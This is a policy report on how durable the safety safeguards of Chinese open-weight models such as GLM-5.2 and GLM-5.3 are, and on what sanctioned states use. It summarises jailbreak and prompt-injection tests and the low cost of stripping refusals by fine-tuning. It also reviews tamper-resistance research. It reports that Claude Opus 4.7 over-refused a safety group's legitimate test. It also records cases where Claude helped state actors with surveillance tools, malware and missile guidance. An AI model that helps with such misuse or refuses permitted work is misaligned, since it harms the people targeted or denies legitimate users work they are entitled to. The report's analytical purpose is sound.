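One trained protection, resistance to hidden instructions from outsiders, is likely to last because whoever runs the model wants to keep it. An AI agent that reads email, for example, can come across a hidden instruction to send confidential files elsewhere. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 31 publicly known attacks of this kind, planted in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded. It then used a program to develop new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models, but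 fewer than the US models. A ministry that downloads GLM-5.2 therefore gets some protection against such attacks.

### Tests with the refusals left in place

CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 produced very different results depending on the request. The first set contained 30 single messages about offensive cyber work, including planning attacks, building exploits, sabotage and evading defences. CAISI stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose in each message because many security tasks are dual-use. Defenders need them as much as attackers do, so a model that helps with an unexplained task has not clearly done anything wrong.

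GLM-5.2 refused most of these requests. CAISI then tried 30 published jailbreaks (prompts to get around a model's refusals) and used the most effective one for each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the time. CAISI also checked how much relevant detail the answers contained, since a model can appear to comply without providing anything useful. The jailbreaks often reduced the detail in GLM-5.2's answers.

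When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on actual exploit development, using ten ExploitBench tasks, the model never refused. CAISI counted how many messages it completed before it refused or a filter stopped it, up to a limit of 300. Ten tasks is a small sample, and a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still have about a 6% chance of refusing none of the ten (0.75¹⁰). Even so, the contrast with the first set is large. GLM-5.2's refusals seem to depend much more on a stated malicious purpose than on the work itself.

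Security companies build exploits to prove that a flaw is serious, so refusing all exploit work would be a poor solution. A closed developer can allow the work for vetted customers and block it for others, but an open-weight developer has to train one set of refusals for everyone. Refusals strict enough to stop attackers also make the model less useful to defenders.

In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the US models, though less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. The US models were tested with their outer filters on, while the Chinese models had none. CAISI measured whether a model answered and how much detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct. The results are therefore evidence of weak safeguards, but they do not show that GLM-5.2 could help anyone make a weapon.

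According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks and none of the dual-use biology tasks set by the safety nonprofit SaferAI. Claude Opus 4.7 refused the cyber tasks so consistently that SaferAI could not finish that test. The GLM-5.2 result seems to contradict CAISI's finding that the model refused most malicious cyber requests. The most likely explanation is that SaferAI set technical tasks, like CAISI's exploit tests, rather than asking openly malicious questions.

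Results for other Chinese models are similar. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's individual cyber tasks, mainly in reverse engineering (figuring out how a program works without seeing its source code), but the refusals hardly slowed the testers. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack simulated networks. They tested the US models without outer safeguards, so the evaluation does not compare how often American and Chinese models refuse.

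Anthropic compared GLM-5.3's safeguards with those of its Claude models. Fasano and colleagues report that attackers using simple techniques could bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

Anthropic was testing a competitor. According to The Next Web, its main public objection to open weights is now safety, whereas it used to stress the theft of its technology. Anthropic also had an advantage in the comparison, because a company trains its models and adjusts its filters against the attacks it knows about. Attacks its own staff choose are therefore likely to be ones Claude already resists. An outside tester with different attacks might have found a smaller gap.

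This advantage affects the Claude results more than the GLM-5.3 figures. Those figures don't fit well with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 was moderately robust to public jailbreaks. Z.ai may have weakened the refusals when it trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, or the difference may be that Anthropic tested technical work and CAISI asked openly malicious questions.

Chinese regulation may explain part of the pattern. The Next Web cites Stanford researcher Graham Webster, who notes that China's AI rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic cyber or biological misuse. Companies under those rules have a stronger reason to train models to refuse political requests than to refuse requests for exploits. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, which would set out the dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

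### Why these tests understate the risk

CAISI tried to get round GLM-5.2's safeguards only by rewording its requests, and it did not test any copy of the model whose refusals had been altered. It therefore describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Someone with the weights can try everything CAISI tried and also change the model, so they should get help at least as often as CAISI's testers did. A low bypass rate in such a test is therefore reassuring only about users who can't or won't alter the weights.

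The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that people can strip GLM-5.3's safeguards for "a few thousand dollars in compute". The committee has a reason to stress the danger because it wants to reduce American reliance on Chinese models, but UK AISI also judges that refusals are often easy to reverse. The sum is small compared with the price of a server that can run GLM-5.3, so a government with the money to run the model could also afford to remove its safeguards.

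Removing a model's refusals does not make it more skilled. CAISI measured GLM-5.2's hacking ability with its trained refusals active, and found no refusals when it checked for them on exploit tasks. A copy with the refusals removed would probably score little better on those tasks, so the published cyber scores are a fair guide to what a state could get from the model. Removing refusals would matter more in biology, where the original model declines some questions, so its refusals there do not show what a state could get from an altered copy.

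### Bypasses of closed models

Closed models are far from secure. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that work for many different harmful requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. If people can also get past the American companies' safeguards, it is unclear how much the outer layers add.

A provider's controls over a hosted model add the most protection after a bypass has happened. Suppose a user finds a prompt that gets working exploits out of the model. The provider may notice the exploits in its logs, or a researcher may report the prompt. The provider can then adjust its filter for all customers, search its records for others who used the same prompt and close their accounts. The user has to find another prompt and another account, without knowing how much the provider has recorded.

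If the user finds a similar prompt for a self-hosted copy of GLM-5.3, Z.ai will probably never hear about it. If someone does report it, Z.ai can train its next model to resist the prompt, but the prompt will still work on the user's copy for as long as they have the files.

A closed developer gets these benefits only if it makes the effort. A company that rarely examines its logs will miss most misuse, and blocking one prompt does little if hundreds of others still work. Far.ai's findings suggest that some large US companies still have a lot to fix. Bans are also less effective against people who can easily open new accounts.

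Strict safeguards can also block legitimate security work. Opus 4.7's refusals stopped SaferAI, a safety organisation, from completing its own test. A small security company without vetted access could face the same refusals during an attack on a customer, and might choose GLM-5.2 because that model would help.

A sanctioned state that uses a US service under a false identity leaves a record and risks losing access halfway through an operation. These may be bigger problems for it than the model's refusals. It avoids both by running a model on its own server, so a weaker open-weight model is more attractive for secret work than one would expect from its test scores alone.

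### Individuals, criminal groups and states

Refusals are most useful against curious individuals. People with little technical knowledge are more likely to ask openly malicious questions, which GLM-5.2 usually declined in CAISI's tests. They are also unlikely to own a server that can run the largest models, so they will probably use a hosted version, which may add its own filters. Many will give up after a refusal or two. This protection is weaker for small models that run on a home computer. It may also weaken over time, because people can share an altered copy as easily as the original.

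A criminal group has more patience, and a few thousand dollars is a minor expense if it expects to extort a large ransom and can use the result against many victims. The House committee cites breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a freely available Chinese program for testing network security, powered by a DeepSeek model. If the model refused any requests, that did not prevent the breaches.

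In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported security researchers' concern that GLM-5.2 was making advanced hacking much cheaper and more accessible. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that defenders gain as well, because a system that stops one attack can help to stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because hospitals cannot change their tactics within a week as ransomware gangs can.

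There is little public evidence so far that the newest model's weak safeguards have led to serious harm. Blog Donweb reports that Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, six weeks after its release. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It does count against predictions of immediate disaster, but six weeks is a short time for attackers to plan an attack and for investigators to discover it and trace the tools used. The developer also has no logs from a self-hosted model, so investigators would have to recover evidence from the victim's network or the attackers' machines.

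Refusals do almost nothing to stop a state. Any government that can run GLM-5.3 has engineers who can remove them, and it can spare a few thousand dollars and, if necessary, weeks of work. Its hackers mostly need technical help that GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 have given testers without any alteration. The limits of the model's skill or a shortage of chips are far more likely to hold the state back. Weapons research is a possible exception, because GLM-5.2 declines some sensitive biology questions and a state would have to change the model to get answers. CAISI's safeguard tests did not address whether those answers would be accurate enough to help.

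## Attempts to make safeguards last

Trained refusals do little against a state because the knowledge they are meant to withhold stays in the weights. Some researchers try to keep that knowledge out of the model, and others train the model so that later changes to its weights have less effect. Before release, developers can also test what an altered copy could do or give defenders early access. Leaving the knowledge out has worked best in tests, though by one estimate restoring it would cost less than $100.

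### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from UK AISI and the research group EleutherAI trained several language models from scratch to test whether a model would remain ignorant of a subject left out of its training data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens of text. One was trained on unfiltered data. For the others, a program searched each document for terms typical of writing about biological threats and flagged any document with two or more, which amounted to fewer than one in ten. In the strict version, the team removed every flagged document. In a milder version, a small AI classifier checked the flagged documents in the data for the last phase of training, and the team kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

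The team tested the models on harmless questions about related biology, as a stand-in for weapons knowledge. The original multiple-choice test was easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scored 46%. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone. On a version that did not show the options side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge matched that of the unfiltered model.

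The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning on the missing subjects for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, over ten times longer than models protected by methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, as a business might do, quickly undid those other methods but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

The protection failed when someone supplied the missing text. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when they could read the abstracts. An AI agent with a search tool could find such text itself. The team notes that a person could use the same tool directly, so the model might add little. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, are less sure, because human experts search their own field better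 than novices do, and a model that knows the subject may likewise find and use more than one that does not. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

Another method, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. It stopped the filtered models from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 305 million tokens is not very much. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, 2026) put the cost of one such fine-tuning run at about $50 in rented computing. That figure assumes the attacker already has suitable text, and O'Brien and colleagues expect getting it to be the harder part. The public dataset that O'Brien and colleagues used contains only fairly harmless material, yet it and its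 tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

Maiwald and colleagues also tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering hurt performance on viral proteins more in larger models and hardly changed performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences reversed almost all of the loss. For the largest model, fine-tuning cost between $47 and $79 and slightly worsened performance on other proteins. The protection was uneven, because a single virus family accounted for about three-quarters of the largest model's loss in predicting viral sequences.

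In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous material, and also trained models to predict it poorly. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step on the removed text that adjusted the weights to make the model's predictions worse. An attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to bring a one-billion-parameter model back to the level of an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage over filtering alone grew with model size, from three times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest, with little loss of general ability.

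In absolute terms this is still very weak protection. The 2.09 million tokens are about a ten-thousandth of the model's original training text, and one modern data-centre chip could train on them in under a minute. The figures look far worse than those in *Deep Ignorance*, but Glarou and Jaggi tested how well a model predicts medical text in general. That probably recovers sooner than the ability to answer specialist questions, which *Deep Ignorance* tested. Nobody has shown that the 20-fold advantage keeps growing in models hundreds of times larger.

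### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise facts that appear in only a small share of documents. It has not worked well for general tendencies. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones, perhaps because a model needs to have seen some bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it.

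Filtering training data is poorly suited to preventing hacking because so much of hacking is ordinary programming. A document that explains how a flaw works helps both those who want to exploit it and those who have to repair it. A model that had never read about memory errors would write worse software. Casper and colleagues list this overlap between attack and defence among the unsolved problems of filtering.

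Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by keeping the base model of GLM-5.2 and improving it through practice on tasks, so the new skill did not come from new text that a filter could have caught. According to Cornelißen, Z.ai wrote in its description of the model that its cyber abilities grew faster than expected, with the largest gains in the later stages of an attack. On ExploitGym, the number of exploits it built within two hours rose from 29 to 105. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai had deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws but had not meant to more than double its score for exploiting them.

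*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) examined why OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss failed at hacking tasks. Most failures came from general weaknesses: the model managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too early on approaches that were working. Developers are trying hard to fix these weaknesses because they also impair office and programming work, and a model that overcomes them will probably be better at hacking too.

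Even in biology, mild filtering of training data may have no effect. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss and also filtered out hazardous material. Wallace and colleagues found that the model performed about as well on biology tests as OpenAI's o4-mini, whose biology data had not been halved. This may be because the remaining papers on a topic still repeat each important fact many times.

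### Training weights to resist change

A developer can also try to train a model to resist tampering. In one approach, the training program repeatedly simulates an attacker's changes to the model, then adjusts the weights so that those changes have less effect. Ideally, anyone who later tries to remove the model's refusals would either fail or ruin its general ability.

Methods for making safeguards last have done much better in their developers' tests than in outside tests. Casper and colleagues found that developers often report that their defences withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When outside teams attacked the same kinds of defence, the best withstood only several hundred training steps.

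*TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with special defences, against the same nine kinds of tampering. For each combination of model and attack, the team tried up to 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. They rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Every model, including the five with special defences, reached at least 0.74.

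One defence, called TAR, lowered the worst result by 0.12, but the protected model scored about 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the unprotected one. A developer would be unlikely to release a model this badly damaged. The team also applied seven defences to three models itself, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

Some defences helped against a much weaker attack. One, with settings tuned for the purpose, cut the harmfulness score of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences could limit accidental damage, for instance when a company fine-tunes a model on its own documents and unintentionally weakens its refusals. They would not stop a government's engineers, who can use the full-strength attack.

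Most of the models had eight billion parameters or fewer, far below GLM-5.3's 753 billion. Hossain and colleagues ran a few tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters and found them about as easy to alter as the smaller ones. The scores also measure whether an answer is compliant and convincing, not whether it would work in a laboratory.

### Testing the worst case before release

If users can remove a model's safeguards, its developer can test it on the assumption that they will. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to the company's "High" danger level in biology, chemistry or cyber attack, and whether its release would significantly advance what open-weight models could already do in biology.

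Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with skilled staff, specialist data and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They trained copies of gpt-oss to stop refusing requests and to become as capable as possible in biology or hacking. They compared the copies with o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below the High level, and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

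The copy of gpt-oss altered for biology beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's internal tests and scored lower on the rest. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1. The copy altered for hacking barely improved on the original and never beat o3. No model got through any of the simulated networks without hints. On most biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level, and the company released it.

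OpenAI was judging its own product, although SecureBio and other outsiders gave feedback. The comparison with rival models was uneven because Wallace and colleagues altered only gpt-oss. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the others than it was, which strengthens the case for releasing it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the reasoning, which is that open-weight models can still reach a dangerous level through a series of small steps, even if each developer shows that its model adds little to what is already available.

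The favourable result also dates from 2025. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed an entire simulated network attack, though only in one of ten attempts. A similar study of a 2026 model might well produce a different result.

No Chinese laboratory is known to have published an equivalent study. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten popular model families released between January and October 2025, including Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5, and found that only gpt-oss came with a test of deliberately altered copies. DeepSeek's 2026 release policy comes closer by requiring tests without the online service's safeguards. However, a model can pass such a test because its trained refusals still work, so the policy, as TechNode described it, does not test what a determined user could do by altering the weights.

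Worst-case testing is useful because a bad result may lead the developer to keep the weights private, but it does not make a released model any safer.

### What two weeks bought for GLM-5.3

Z.ai planned to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks after announcing the model on 14 August 2026, to strengthen the safeguards and give selected security partners early access. Axios reported that the company also offered to scan the code of open-source projects for flaws. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, whose company competes with Z.ai, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

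The weights came out on 28 August, according to both IT之家 and Cornelißen, who reported the release the next day. noze gives 25 August, but the later date is more likely and fits the planned two weeks exactly. Z.ai said it had used the time for a comprehensive safety evaluation. IT之家's report of the announcement doesn't mention any findings from the evaluation or any resulting change to the model.

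Anthropic later bypassed the released model's safeguards easily, and Irregular met no refusals, so any strengthening was probably limited. Without comparable tests from before the delay, outsiders cannot tell whether the model's refusals changed at all.

The delay was more useful as a head start for defenders. Partners could search their own software with the model before attackers had it, and Z.ai could report flaws to the people who maintain the affected programs. But two weeks is short for this work. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details, and customers still have to install the fix after that. Defenders with access to closed models already had four to seven months to prepare, by UK AISI's estimate. Two more weeks add about an eighth to a four-month window, and only for the partners Z.ai selected.

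Casper and colleagues say staged release also lets a developer watch how early users behave and change its plans before it irreversibly publishes the weights. That requires a developer willing to delay further or cancel. Z.ai acknowledged from the start that it would have no control over how people changed or used the model once the weights were public, and it published them roughly on the schedule it had announced.

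### Published commitments and open problems

Chinese developers have made safety promises, most of them broad. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework, to define what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Two years later Z.ai released GLM-5.2 without such a framework. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed commitments drawn up by China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour and be more open about their safety work.

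The most detailed Chinese proposal is a framework for managing the risks of frontier models, including cyber attack and biological weapons. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, published it with Concordia AI in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model should not cross. The laboratory then tested a range of Chinese and foreign models and found that none crossed a red line. The framework is not binding on companies, and the result is weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026.

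The companies' documentation gives few signs of lasting safeguards. Casper and colleagues found one to three sentences about safety filtering of training data for Qwen3, and none for DeepSeek-R1 or GLM-4.5. They found no mention of training to resist tampering for any of the ten model families, Chinese or Western. A company may have taken measures it did not document, and Western developers were often almost as brief. Google, for example, also wrote one to three sentences on filtering for Gemma 3.

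The same paper, whose authors include four people from UK AISI, lists 16 open technical problems. They cover filtering, resistant training, testing, staged release and ways to trace a model after publication. A developer can hide an identifying mark in the weights, but current marks often disappear when users compress or fine-tune the model. Researchers can also compare two sets of weights to see whether one descends from the other. This comparison could help them follow copies on public sites, but not a copy that a ministry keeps on its own server.

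A developer could also publish most of a model but keep a small part on its own servers, so that nobody could run the whole model without connecting to the company. This would preserve some control, but it would slow the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. It would also remove the independence that attracts many legitimate users to open weights.

UK AISI believes no current approach guarantees safety, but several together could meaningfully reduce the risk. Casper and colleagues add that private companies have limited reasons to invest in this work.

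### Why a state can get past these protections

A government can choose whichever strong model has the weakest protection. If Z.ai filtered its next model and Moonshot did not, a state that wanted the knowledge removed from Z.ai's model would download Moonshot's. It could also keep using unfiltered models that are already public. Filtering would therefore hold back a state only if all the leading developers adopted it, and only once the older models were too weak to be useful.

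A state with capable engineers could still try to reverse the filtering. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker much like such a state, with skilled staff and a large budget but no means to build a comparable model. If Z.ai had filtered GLM-5.2, and 305 million tokens were enough to restore the missing knowledge, the training would take about 7.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, assuming 40 billion active weights and about six operations per weight per token. That is about $240 of computing at the prices Maiwald and colleagues use. The real cost would be higher, because a larger model may need more text and full fine-tuning of GLM-5.2 needs the memory of about 85 H200s. Even a hundred times as much, about $24,000, would be a small expense for a government.

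A state without specialists in a field might get little help there from a model whose training data was carefully filtered, because its engineers cannot teach the model facts that their country does not have. States with established weapons programmes can draw on their own scientists and archives. Filtering offers less protection against hacking from the start, because hacking skill grows out of the programming ability that developers want their models to have.

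The developer decides before release whether to build lasting safeguards into a model's weights. A sanctioned state has made no promises to Z.ai or Moonshot about how it will use a model, and it can get a copy without either company knowing. Its engineers can then spend as long as they like trying to remove whatever protection the weights contain.

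## What sanctioned states are known to use

In July 2025 CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, reported a malware attack on Ukrainian government bodies. The malware used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to help collect information from infected computers. CERT-UA attributed the malware with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that the US and British governments identify as part of Russian military intelligence. Later that year Google said it had also seen APT28 use the malware. This is probably the clearest public case of a sanctioned state using a Chinese open-weight model.

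The model had 32 billion parameters, a small fraction of the number in the 2026 flagships. The malware reached it through Hugging Face's online service instead of a Russian server, so Hugging Face, an American company, could have cut the hackers off. Most other well-documented cases involve closed American models, whose providers can see how people use them.

### Four grades of evidence

The public evidence varies a good deal in strength, from account logs to guesses about what a government would probably want.

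1. **Confirmed state use.** Direct evidence, such as account logs or captured malware, ties a government body or its hackers to a model.
2. **State-linked use.** The evidence points to a company or group that works for a government or has its backing.
3. **Public use.** Ordinary people in the country use the model.
4. **Inference.** Officials have expressed an interest in AI, or analysts reason that the state could run such a model and would want to.

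These grades cover who used AI, not which model they used. For example, Iranian state use of Anthropic's Claude is well confirmed but is only indirect evidence about Iranian use of DeepSeek or Qwen.

### Iran

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on accounts the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so the Iranian propagandists the report describes used foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which hide a user's location. They often revealed who they were by naming their institutions and roles in conversation with Claude.

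Three accounts belonged to people working in or for state propaganda institutions, one of them under the culture ministry. They used Claude to write campaign plans, manuals and fake personas, and to turn government bulletins into posts that seemed to come from independent writers. They worked in six languages and planned to cover 20. During the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, one campaign falsely attributed claims to Western research institutes.

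Another 16 accounts belonged to two linked units that Anthropic ties with high confidence to Iran's paramilitary and domestic security forces. One unit claimed to have watched and profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. It used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and pick out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other unit, in Qom, had Claude build a browser extension that posed as a prayer-times tool and collected people's identities from social networks. Claude refused requests that were openly for profiling or propaganda, but it often helped with the surveillance software.

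Another Iran-linked user compiled public information on US naval forces in the region into targeting handbooks, which included a list of personnel taken from captions on military photographs. The same user designed parts of a domestic mass surveillance system for the Iranian state.

*AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026), by the security company Recorded Future, collects many other cases from earlier research. The models it names are usually ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. One group that probably answers to Iran's intelligence ministry reportedly used ChatGPT to refine a script for an April attack that deleted databases at an American vehicle-tracking service. Recorded Future concludes that AI sped up the existing work of Iranian hackers and propagandists but gave them no new abilities. It considers propaganda to have benefited most. The makers of a series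 of viral anti-American videos, whose customers include the Iranian government, need about a day to produce two minutes of film.

Evidence that Iran runs open-weight models is less specific. Analysts cited in the Financial Times' *How Iran's military harnesses ChatGPT* say that Iran has built much of its AI infrastructure on open-source and locally designed models, which it keeps on closed networks. The article does not name the models, so they could be Chinese, American (such as Meta's Llama) or both. Sharif University in Tehran, which has close military ties, also developed a national AI platform that would keep working if the country disconnected from the internet. Iran began testing it in 2025. In April 2026 Israeli and US air strikes severely damaged the data centre that hosts the platform's core.

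Iranian officials often speak about military AI but give few details. *From AI-powered missiles to drone swarms* (2026), from the state broadcaster PressTV, describes AI in missile guidance, satellite image processing, drone swarms and air defence. Davidi, in an opinion blog at The Times of Israel, reports that Hossein Salami, a late commander of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), called AI essential to precision targeting, and that parliament approved a national AI document in June 2024. These statements are good evidence of interest, but Recorded Future found no independent confirmation that Iran has used AI on the battlefield.

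Some analysts infer from Iran's interest and opportunity that it probably uses open-weight models. In March, Fortune (2026) quoted an executive at the data protection company Teramind as saying that Iran does not need a Western model because it can download Llama or DeepSeek and run it locally. The Washington Institute's *Iran and the AI Threats We Cannot See*, published in November, argues that Anthropic's cases offer a glimpse of what Iran may be doing with open-weight models that no provider monitors. That is reasonable, but the cases are evidence of Iran's aims, not of which models it runs. The article also cites an August statement by an IRGC adviser, Mohammad Reza Naqdi, that the force had orders to prepare for operations on enemy territory far from Iran, but the statement as reported there does not mention AI.

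### The weapons cell in Yemen

Anthropic also found a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The Washington Institute places the group in territory held by the Houthis, an Iranian-backed armed movement that controls much of the north but is not a recognised government. The group assigned different jobs to several copies of Claude. Claude's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the group's requests.

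The group test-fired a guided rocket, and the test appears to have failed. Within hours its members went back to Claude to find out why. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. But by the time Anthropic banned the accounts, they had built a set of simulation tools that run offline without Claude.

Those tools are ordinary software, so the case does not show a group switching from Claude to an open-weight model. It shows that temporary access to a closed model can have lasting results, because Anthropic could block the group's new questions but could not take back the code Claude had already written.

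### Russia

Anthropic attributes one of its most serious cases to a Russian-speaking hacker whose activity matches public reporting on the group Midnight Blizzard. The US government has linked that group to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The hacker used Claude in operations against more than 20 organisations, many of them Ukrainian government bodies and drone suppliers, and stole hundreds of gigabytes of data. Claude helped write software for the operations and run them, and it reworked malware that security products had detected.

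Four other Russian accounts produced articles and broadcast text for state media, including RT and Sputnik. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find intermediaries in China and Hong Kong and to write to suppliers in three languages. In briefings to a director, the manager openly described the work as a way to get around European trade controls.

Russian companies already build on Chinese models. T-Bank, a private bank under US sanctions, made its T-pro 2.0 model in 2025 by further training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and giving it a vocabulary better suited to Russian. Yandex said in February 2025 that it had used Qwen weights as the starting point for training YandexGPT 5 Pro. State-controlled Sber says it trains its GigaChat models from scratch, but the large version it released in November 2025 follows the published design of DeepSeek V3. A company that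 copies a design must still do the expensive training itself, whereas T-Bank and Yandex started with weights that Alibaba had already trained.

T-Bank and Yandex are the best evidence that companies in a sanctioned country can build products on a Chinese model. They are weaker evidence about the Russian state, since they are private companies with their own customers. However, around the start of 2025 the Kremlin published President Putin's instruction to the government and Sber to develop cooperation with China on AI.

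Russian-speaking criminals also seem interested. Axios reported in June that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them. A security consultant who followed the discussions said much of the AI-written malware in circulation was still poor. The forum posts do not show whether any of these hackers worked for the state.

### North Korea

The evidence on North Korea is thinner and again mostly concerns American products. The Day After AI's *Anthropic Report Highlights AI Misuse in Cyber Extortion, Fraud and Ransomware* (2025) summarises an earlier Anthropic report, whose cases included North Korean operatives using Claude in employment fraud. In such schemes, North Koreans take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities and send their wages home. The South Korean security company Genians reported in September 2025 that Kimsuky,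 a North Korean hacking group, had used ChatGPT to make a fake South Korean military identity card. The Financial Times reports that Google found North Korean hackers using Gemini, though much less than Iranian hackers did.

In a report on threats to banks, the American security company CrowdStrike (2026) says North Korean groups stole billions of dollars in digital assets in 2025 and that their methods included "AI-powered deception". Its announcement does not link the thefts to any particular model. Trend Micro's *Annual APT Report 2025* describes North Korea's AI infrastructure as illicit and aided by Russia. This description suggests that Russia may supply hardware or expertise, but it does not identify the software North Korea runs.

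The United Nations is no longer much help in tracking what sanctioned states use. Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, and the panel's mandate ended in April 2024. Eleven countries, including the United States and South Korea, have since set up their own monitoring team, but it lacks UN authority.

North Korea has strong reasons to run a model on its own server. Few of its citizens have access to the global internet, and a foreign provider's logs could expose an operation. But these reasons only suggest that it does so, and they apply equally to a Chinese model and an American open-weight one such as gpt-oss.

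### DeepSeek's popularity with the public

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek had 56% of the market in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, compared with 89% in China. An Associated Press story on the report, carried by ClickOrlando (2026), puts the share at about 25% in Iran and 23% in Syria. Microsoft attributes DeepSeek's success partly to its free chatbot, and notes that DeepSeek did best where US services face restrictions or foreign technology is hard to get.

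The figures are good evidence that restrictions push people towards Chinese products, but they do not measure use of the weights, because the app runs on DeepSeek's own servers. According to the Associated Press, DeepSeek's popularity in many countries was associated with its being the default chatbot on phones from companies such as Huawei. The data also do not separate officials from other users.

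Market share also doesn't show how many people use AI. If 40 of every 100 people in a country use AI and four of them choose DeepSeek, its share is 10%. If only eight of every 100 use AI in another country and four of them choose DeepSeek, its share is 50%, even though the same proportion of the population uses it. Belarus and Cuba have two of the highest DeepSeek shares, and both have low AI use overall.

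Measurements of AI use are shaky in the countries most relevant to this report. According to the *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (2025), Microsoft starts with usage data from its own products, then adjusts for how many people have desktop computers and how much they use phones instead. AIport, in a critique of the method, quotes Microsoft's warning that these data are limited in Russia and Iran and that its estimates there may be incomplete. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) still reports that the share of people using any AI tool grew by 31% in Iran, 28% in Belarus and 25% in Russia between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026.

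### The South Korean bank breaches

The South Korean bank breaches that the House committee cites became public on 30 September 2026. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the breaches affected at least seven financial institutions and exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people, including incomes and borrowing histories. President Lee Jae Myung said there were signs that the attacker had used AI agents.

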